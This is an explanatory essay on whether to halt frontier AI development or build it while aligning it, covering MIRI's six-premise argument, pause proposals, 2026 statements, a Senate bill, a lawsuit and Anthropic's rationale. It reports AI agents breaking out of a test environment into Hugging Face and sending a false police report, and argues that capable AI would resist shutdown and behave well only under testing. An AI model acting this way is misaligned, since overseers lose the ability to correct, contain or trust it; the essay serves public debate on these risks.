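# Halting frontier AI development or building it while trying to align it: the two cases and where they part

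## What is being proposed, and who proposes it

AI systems may soon exceed human ability, and people who agree that such systems could escape human control or kill everyone disagree about whether to halt their development. One camp wants governments to stop the development of more capable systems by international agreement. The other camp, which works largely inside the companies building these systems, holds that research on making AI safe goes best there and that someone less careful would take the lead if its members left. Proposals between these two positions would slow development without stopping it. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies endorsed slower progress but still declined to stop.

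Both camps have published warnings about frontier AI. The campaign for a halt centers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gave human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods. The head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the danger lower. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI's growing role in building its own successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control the result.

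The odds they give differ widely. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints remarks in which Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described experts as split between a 2–20% and a 90%-plus chance that AI destroys civilization. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has himself given both 10% (within 20 years) and more than 50%. Nobody has a method for ruling the catastrophe out. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

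*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Compute* is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run models.

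*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It comes in degrees. Amodei, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), puts mundane help at one end, such as models writing code to filter data, which companies have used for years. At the other end is a model that builds its successor with no human involvement, which does not exist yet. The industry has moved well away from the mundane end. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

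### The proposals, from strictest to loosest

A **halt** is an enforced stop to building more capable general AI, with no set end date. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, describes a global moratorium on frontier systems that would last until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. MIRI's researchers don't think governments could impose this immediately, so they first want an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to monitor and restrict AI development. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told Canadian legislators that the restrictions would apply to pushing very powerful general systems toward superintelligence, not to AI in general (testimony on openparliament.ca). The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial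 Superintelligence* would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research.

The best-known advocates of a halt are Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the case to a general audience in a bestselling book published in September 2025. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) named both Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among those who had praised the book. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

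A **pause** stops development for a limited time, or until there is an agreement or a safety result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes roughly this position. Lifland, writing for the group, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious, while the US tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This condition for resuming makes his proposal a pause, but its aim is close to MIRI's, since he also wants nobody to build existentially dangerous AI until developers know with high confidence how to do it safely.

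A **conditional pause** is a commitment to stop only if a model crosses a set danger threshold before matching safeguards exist. It can bind one company or all of them. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four versions:

- Companies pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Companies agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several companies, all of which pause if any model fails.
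- The law requires companies to run the tests, and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Something like the voluntary version already exists. Several companies have published safety policies that contain what Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, calls conditional red lines. OpenAI, for instance, has pledged to pause development at a risk level it labels "critical" until it can build better controls. The weak point is who decides whether a model has crossed the line. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" line, but that OpenAI had not yet confirmed whether it had.

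**Pacing** slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping training or research. It has no natural end date and covers the frontier companies, ideally in every country. Amodei, its most prominent supporter, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Pacing measures vary widely in strictness. Anthropic has made a mild commitment to wait 14 days before a new model may help build the next one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a much stricter measure, a maximum risk threshold, such as requiring a company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. If no company could show that it met such a limit, the limit would amount to a halt.

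The remaining option is to build at **full speed**. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the paths open to the United States distinguishes a light-touch approach, which mostly lets companies act as they see fit, from a national project in which the US races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI development worldwide. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official and a prominent opponent of slowing down, has argued that adversaries without the same qualms would catch up.

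The second camp's strategy, building at the frontier, is separate from this scale. It concerns who should build the most capable models, and its supporters can favor almost any speed. Amodei combines it with pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

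### What people have meant by "pause"

A good deal of the argument has been between people using one word for different plans. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. They could not agree on what a pause was. The blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*:

- A *simple pause* means that companies stop for six months or so, starting now. The organizers could not find anyone to argue for it.
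- A *surgical pause* comes just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have better models to study, and lasts no longer than the lead over less careful rivals. With a two-year lead over China, that means a stop of just under two years.
- A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have set up an agency to vet frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.
- A *total stop* has no planned end, which makes it a halt.

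A fifth group wanted no pause. David Manheim, who argued for the regulatory version, came to think that many opponents were arguing against something supporters had not proposed.

People also make different assumptions about what a pause would stop. Most pause proposals concern training new models rather than running existing ones. In Astral Codex Ten's 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause has to explain that the chatbots people already use would keep running in both the US and China.

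The opponent in that dialogue makes a more consequential mistake, repeatedly answering a proposal for a joint US-Chinese pause by saying that China would race ahead while America stood still. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. That objection doesn't apply to a stop that everyone keeps, where the difficulty is getting everyone to sign and detecting violations.

Some people nonetheless support a stop by one company, and the idea was actively debated in November 2026. Alexander had criticized activists who concentrate on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which he called SURA, though he still backed a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but granted that the practical differences were smaller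 than they looked. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, then described a milder plan, in which a single lab announces that it has stopped frontier training, on terms it defines itself. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. The lab would lose some of its lead but would not permanently lose its place at the frontier.

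### From the six-month letter to September 2026

The first proposal to reach a wide public was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs could keep developing existing systems, and would use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Bengio (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. No such pause followed. Alexander judged that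 the six-month request was a compromise that almost nobody favored as written, and that people signed to support one or another of the positions behind it.

The next major appeal, also from the Future of Life Institute, had no time limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The ban's duration makes it a halt, but its scope is narrower than MIRI's because it names only superintelligence and leaves open how close to it developers may come. The breadth of support was new. Prince Harry and Bannon signed alongside Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among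 the signatories.

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually carried 1,386 names. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a halt or for any company to slow down yet.

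The signatures are mixed evidence of opinion in the labs. In an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the statement. But the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. The wording also let people sign for different reasons. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Soares still considered the statement "softpedaling", because it mentioned security measures and oversight when he thought the technology could wipe out humanity.

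The heads of the companies went further on Saturday 12 September 2026. Days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Berkowitz gives the sequence in US Eastern time. At 10 a.m. Amodei published his essay on pacing, calling for a slowdown now, not only preparation for one. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but SpaceX was conspicuously absent from the July statement. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

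The four men had not agreed on what "slow" meant, and Berkowitz observed that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the effort would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. On the halt side, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares pacing to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop the car.

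The labs' leaders and their critics now agree that progress is too fast, but they disagree about most of what follows from that. They disagree about whether alignment research needs frontier models or could continue for years with existing ones, and whether failures will appear while people can still correct them or only once a system is too capable to contain. They also disagree about whether safety researchers inside a lab make its models less dangerous or mainly help it move faster. Other disputes concern whether competitors and China would stop if the leading companies did, and whether governments could verify a halt and keep enforcing it as chips and training methods improve. There is also disagreement about how much the world would lose by waiting, in delayed or lost cures and prosperity, and how much safety the extra time would provide.

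## The case for halting

The main argument for a halt is about how people build AI, and it applies to careful companies as much as careless ones. MIRI set it out in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares made it for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It rests on six premises, some based on observations of existing AI and others on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

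### The argument in six premises

*Premise 1: Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody chooses a system's goals directly.*

A programmer can set a thermostat to 20 degrees by writing that number into its code, but a company can't write honesty into a chatbot this way. Its engineers choose a learning algorithm, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score better, and they can't determine the finished system's goals by reading those numbers. Hinton has compared writing the algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. This premise is empirical, and few people in the field dispute it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whom Bensinger and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work."

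*Premise 2: Training rewards behavior, and many different goals would produce the same behavior.*

A student can get full marks on an ethics exam without being ethical. MIRI's main example of behavior that doesn't reveal its motive is the human sweet tooth. Natural selection favored whatever spread people's genes, and for most of history a taste for sugar and fat led people to nourishing food. Then people invented junk food, and the same taste led them away from good nutrition. Watching early humans eat would not have shown whether they wanted nutrition or sweetness, because the two went together.

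In principle, good behavior fits many goals, but how far the goals that training produces stray from the intended ones is an empirical question, and evolution is only one case. Bensinger and colleagues grant that modern training is much less random than natural selection, but they think the analogy holds because both processes find simple solutions that work and then build on them.

Researchers divide the alignment problem in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. *Inner alignment* means getting the system to adopt the chosen goal. Popular stories about AI tend to feature failures of outer alignment, in which a machine grants a wish too literally. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, since developers don't yet know how to give a system a goal they have chosen.

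*Premise 3: A system that can finish long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently.*

The chess program Stockfish always plays to win, and when its opponent blocks one plan it finds another. Having a goal here just means steering toward an outcome despite obstacles, whether or not the system has any feelings about it. An AI that could run an engineering project for months would need the same persistence. Suppose its goal is to get a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be, and so is a person who wants to switch the system off or retrain it to do something else, because either would leave the ball at the bottom. A competent AI with almost any goal would therefore resist correction, even if it had no survival instinct.

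This step is mostly conceptual and less secure than the first two. Stockfish has one goal in every game, but it is less obvious that a language model has a single goal, since it can work hard on one user's task and then equally hard on a contrary task for the next user.

*Premise 4: A system far more capable than its makers could act on a wrong goal irreversibly.*

Machines don't tend to stop improving at human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to beating any human player in three days. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI's lower bound for superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments and construction would slow them down, but MIRI still expects them to beat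 humanity as surely as a modern army would beat a medieval one. They could do this without being hostile, if people were in the way of their goals.

One objection from economics is that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners, because by the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. Bensinger and colleagues reply that the argument fails once the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading. When people got cars, they did not keep trading with their horses, and many horses were slaughtered and made into glue.

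The predicted outcome of such a contest is an extrapolation, though. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start with control of the factories, the armies and the power supply. MIRI answers that people will give an AI much of its access to these themselves, because an AI sealed off from the world would be useless to them.

*Premise 5: The first such system must therefore be right before anyone can learn from its failure.*

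Developers improve today's models by releasing them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If one failure is fatal, they won't have the chance to fix it. Testing an AI that has no real chance of seizing control also can't show whether it would do so if it could, because a trustworthy system and one waiting for an opportunity would both be expected to behave well. Similarly, an employer can't learn whether a job candidate would abuse power by watching the candidate win a board game under supervision.

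The premise is largely conceptual because it follows from irreversibility. But it also assumes, as an empirical matter, that failures in weaker systems won't teach developers enough about fatal ones. Frontier developers disagree most on this point.

*Premise 6: No existing method gives that assurance.*

When MIRI published the essay in 2025, the most important alignment technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers that people would rate highly. Raters who can't follow a plan can only judge whether it looks good. MIRI compares the method to training a tiger with a whip. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with pain, but it doesn't learn to care whether its trainer lives. A slightly cleverer tiger would realize that killing the trainer also ends the whipping.

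Looking inside the model may not solve this either. The same mechanisms make a system both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate "badness" component to find and remove. Training a model to avoid dangerous-looking thoughts may only teach it to hide them. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence and set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later amid resignations.

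From these premises, MIRI's research leaders conclude that extinction is more than 90% likely without an aggressive policy response soon. If the six premises were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance that all six would hold would be about 53%. To get above 90%, each would have to be more than 98% likely. The premises aren't really independent, since the fifth mostly follows from the fourth, and MIRI also thinks that many different routes lead to extinction. The demand for a halt doesn't depend on the higher number, because for many people a 10% chance that everyone dies would be reason enough to stop.

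### Why more safety research would not be enough

The six premises could also support having companies spend far more on alignment, but MIRI objects that this may not leave enough time. In 2025 its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. They could easily see the alignment work taking "multiple generations of researchers".

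Suppose, for illustration, that alignment research needs forty more years at its present pace and superintelligence is five years away. The research would have to go eight times as fast to be ready in time. Extra money speeds up work that people can do in parallel, but not steps that depend on earlier results. A company could move engineers from building more capable models to studying safety, but its rivals would keep to the old schedule, and the fastest developer sets the deadline. Shifting effort while the race continues can't close a gap that large, so every developer would have to stop.

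MIRI's second reason for thinking money would not help much is that even a well-funded crash program would probably fail to recognize which solutions were lethal. Whoever ran the program would have to pick out the few experts who could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas to regulators and to themselves. Those experts would then need the power to reject every proposal if none was good enough. MIRI does not think enough such experts exist, and funding more proposals would not add to their number.

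The labs usually answer that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves, which could compress decades of work into years. MIRI considers this unsound because it means trusting unaligned systems with work that nobody can check.

This part of the argument depends on MIRI's estimate of how much work alignment still needs. If alignment needed three more years instead of forty, a short pause or slower development might be enough. The estimate is a judgment based on MIRI's two decades of work on the problem and the field's record so far, and nobody has a way to measure how much work remains.

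The stop would also have to be worldwide. Bensinger and colleagues write that oversight in the US and a few allied countries "will not suffice", since a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be as deadly built by a democracy as by a dictatorship. They also oppose waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can predict when AI will pass the point of no return, and the more the economy comes to depend on AI, the more disruptive it will be to switch off.

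*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's governance researchers, compares a halt with three alternatives: a US national project, a light-touch approach (roughly today's situation), and a standoff in which countries slow one another's progress by threatening sabotage. In the table below, "lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
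|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' opinions, and the top row assumes that governments have managed to put a halt in place. The drawbacks they list include that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would slow the benefits from AI, and is "not a complete strategy".

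### What the time is for

A halt is an incomplete strategy because someone still has to solve alignment during it. MIRI wants alignment research to catch up with capabilities research. In particular, it would like a theory that relates how a system behaves in training to how it would behave once it could take over. It thinks safe designs probably exist in principle, but that today's methods are far from achieving them.

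Yudkowsky and Soares also put hope in human cognitive enhancement, meaning biological methods of making people considerably more intelligent than today's best researchers. This would address what MIRI sees as a shortage of people who can recognize a good solution. Unlike a newly trained network, an enhanced person would also start out with human desires. Enhancement is speculative, since nobody has yet made anyone that much smarter, and it would be slow. If the method worked only on embryos, the first beneficiaries would need about twenty years to grow up. This is one more reason MIRI has little interest in a pause of six months, or even a few years.

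MIRI changed its work for the same reason. It started in 2000 and spent most of its existence on technical alignment research and on drawing people into the field. In mid-2023 it began shifting toward policy and public communication, a change it announced in early 2024. The reasoning is that if the research can't be ready in time, an organization that believes in it does more good by trying to get more time.

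Advocates of a halt have said more clearly what should end one than what would persuade them that it is unnecessary. MIRI's minimum condition for building superintelligence is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. Bensinger and colleagues name no experimental result that would change their minds, and under their premises the two most obvious candidates would not be enough. They hold that no amount of testing in artificial settings can show that a superintelligence is friendly, so years of good behavior by AI models would count for little. They also expect the prospects to be "grim" even with working tools for reading a model's internals. A good theory would count for more, but its first real test would be on the dangerous system itself.

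The position is consistent, because if its premises are right, reassuring evidence would be hard to get in advance. But people who doubt the premises can't expect experiments over the next few years to resolve their disagreement with MIRI unless the results are bad.

### The argument from consent

Another argument for halting is that a few companies are making a decision on behalf of everyone alive, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. This objection would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy, just as a doctor who is confident in an experimental drug must still get the patient's consent. Sanders made the point in political terms in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, saying that the future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that people throughout the world must determine it.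 The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement had already made strong public support a condition for going ahead, separate from scientific agreement on safety.

Solving alignment would make part of this worry more pressing. An aligned superintelligence does what its developers and users intend, so someone has to decide what it should do. If it obeyed a small group perfectly, that group could use it to make their rule permanent. If the public had not yet discussed how people would earn a living or who would control the military, those questions would already be settled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accordingly counts international legitimacy and slower social disruption among the advantages of a halt.

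However, the consent argument supports a different kind of halt from MIRI's. This halt would end once the public had decided, perhaps after years instead of decades. If the public chose to go ahead, the consent objection would no longer apply, even if MIRI thought the choice suicidal.

It is also unclear whose consent would be enough. Americans elected Donald Trump, who said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One could call his election a democratic decision to race, though people in other countries had no vote in it and a superintelligence would affect them just as much. No one has asked the patients who might die waiting for a cure that AI could have found sooner, either.

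### The demand in Congress and in court

In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. He then targeted the technology itself in a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

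The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The US would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

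The ban would cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition covers human-level AI, although press accounts described the target as AI that exceeds human ability, and a strict regulator might apply it to models already on sale. The new department would supervise the destruction of any system that qualified. Roll Call reported that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to modify their own functions.

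The bill's ban fits MIRI's argument better than its pause does. The pause would end once the department had its rules and review process in place, but if no existing method can show that a very capable system is safe, the reviewers would have no reliable test to apply. The bill would also bind only the US until other countries agreed to something similar. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause for that reason.

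Sanders has relied heavily on the AI companies' own promises. In a letter to the companies, he called their conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and quoted pledges by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to pause or stop under certain conditions. Some of their employees agree with him. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, endorsed the bill and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

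When the bill's sponsors unveiled it, the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, but if the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would also need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

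The other attempt was a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

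The suit depends much less on predictions about superintelligence than MIRI's argument does, and it starts from things that have already happened. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the others, opens with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It also alleges that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they name five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They also cite the companies' own statements that the technology might one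 day destroy humanity, and argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. A court order would stop only the companies named in the suit, so even if the plaintiffs won completely, the worldwide halt that MIRI wants would still have to be negotiated. Such an order would nevertheless go further than one plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, was willing to go in September. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the head of the Alliance praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Seven weeks later, his organization was asking a judge to freeze frontier development.

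## The case for building at the frontier

The November lawsuit would freeze Anthropic, among other companies, yet its founders started it in 2021 out of fears much like the plaintiffs'. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the six-month letter, was their first full account of why people with those fears should build AI themselves. In it, the company conceded that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition might lead companies or nations to deploy systems they couldn't trust. It said it might even prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected.

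Amodei has since added to the case, mainly in his essays of September and November 2026. These texts contain four arguments, often in the same paragraph. The arguments have different premises, and only some of them count against a halt that every country kept.

| Argument | What has to be true | Does it count against a halt that everyone keeps? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Dangerous properties appear only in very capable models, and researchers can study them properly only inside a company that builds such models. | Yes, if existing models are too weak to teach researchers what they need |
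| Substitution | Someone will build powerful AI whatever one company does, and a careful builder lowers the risk. | No, because nobody would take the company's place |
| Influence | Rivals copy a leading company's safety practices, governments listen to it, and this does more good than its extra speed does harm. | Hardly, because there would be no race to influence |
| Benefit | AI will soon save many lives, authoritarian states would abuse a lead, and developers can make the risk small. | The lives do, but the rivalry doesn't unless someone cheats |

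### Access: studying dangerous models means building them

Anthropic's researchers think science moves fastest when scientists work closely with what they study, which for AI safety means training and testing real systems. Anthropic granted that this alone doesn't require the largest models, since small ones could show the same problems, but it gave several reasons to think they don't.

Some dangers may arise only in systems near human level. For example, a model can behave well just for a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. Some safety methods also work only with strong models. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and researchers learn little if the systems argue badly. Methods that work on one size of model may fail on the next, so researchers have to test them at each size. Anthropic also expected that if large models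 turned out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger could come only from large models.

None of this yet shows that safety researchers need to work for a company that builds frontier models, because they could study another company's models. Anthropic argued in a footnote that outsiders who can only send a model questions and read its answers can't retrain it or examine its internal workings, so the research has to happen where developers build the models. This step is weaker than the others, because a developer could choose to give outsiders more access. Anthropic has begun to do so, giving embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The company also thought that some of the work didn't need frontier models. It planned to train deceptive tendencies into small models so that it could study them in systems too weak to do harm.

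The access argument also depends on the date. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he considered the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

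This is a good reason to have rejected the six-month letter, but it weakens the access argument today. If existing models can keep researchers busy almost endlessly, researchers have less need of stronger ones. Amodei concludes that companies should slow down. An advocate of a halt could agree with him about how much there is to learn from existing models and conclude that companies should stop building stronger ones and study those they have, unless alignment research does need each new generation.

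### Substitution: someone else would build it

Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

For the bet to succeed, a company must be more careful than its rivals and must also avoid speeding them up too much. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a careful company's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's would carry 20%. If the careful company leaves, the rival wins and the risk is 20%. If it stays and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15%. But a strong extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying raised both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the average would be 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had left. In this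 example, leaving is the better choice if hurrying raises both risks by more than a third.

Until recently, Amodei treated the first premise as close to certain. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he thought in January 2026 that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay Amodei published that month, Mowshowitz took the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei has also said that many trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him whenever he proposed even slight restraint.

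By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down voluntarily, and he gave two reasons for the change. AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both reasons make racing look more dangerous, which changes what is worth trying to negotiate, but neither is evidence that competitors have become more willing to stop.

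Anyone at a frontier company can make the substitution argument, that others would build the technology anyway, and if they all do, the result is a race nobody intended. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) doesn't reject the argument outright, and says he has no confident answer about what is right in that situation. But he thinks that people who take it on themselves to build superintelligence have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change those circumstances. A company that sincerely believed the substitution argument would want to change them so that the argument no longer applied.

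### Influence: the race to the top

A company at the frontier might also change how everyone else builds AI, though the 2023 essay said little about how this would happen. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes, Matuschak complained that the company hadn't explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or why its own founders, funders and staff would resist enormous incentives to go faster.

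Amodei answers the first complaint with the *race to the top*, his name for using competition to spread safety practices. Any company can use published safety techniques. Responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices. Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the industry. Amodei argues that in these ways Anthropic could make AI as a whole less dangerous than if the company had never existed.

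Amodei's best example is recruiting. When an engineer with several offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the engineer to tell the other companies that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This works even if they don't care about safety, because they don't want to lose engineers. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralized and often implicit.

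The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits notice and that rivals can adopt without falling behind. It should work less well for a practice that delays a company by months, because a rival that doesn't copy it gains ground, and some engineers will prefer the company with the better model.

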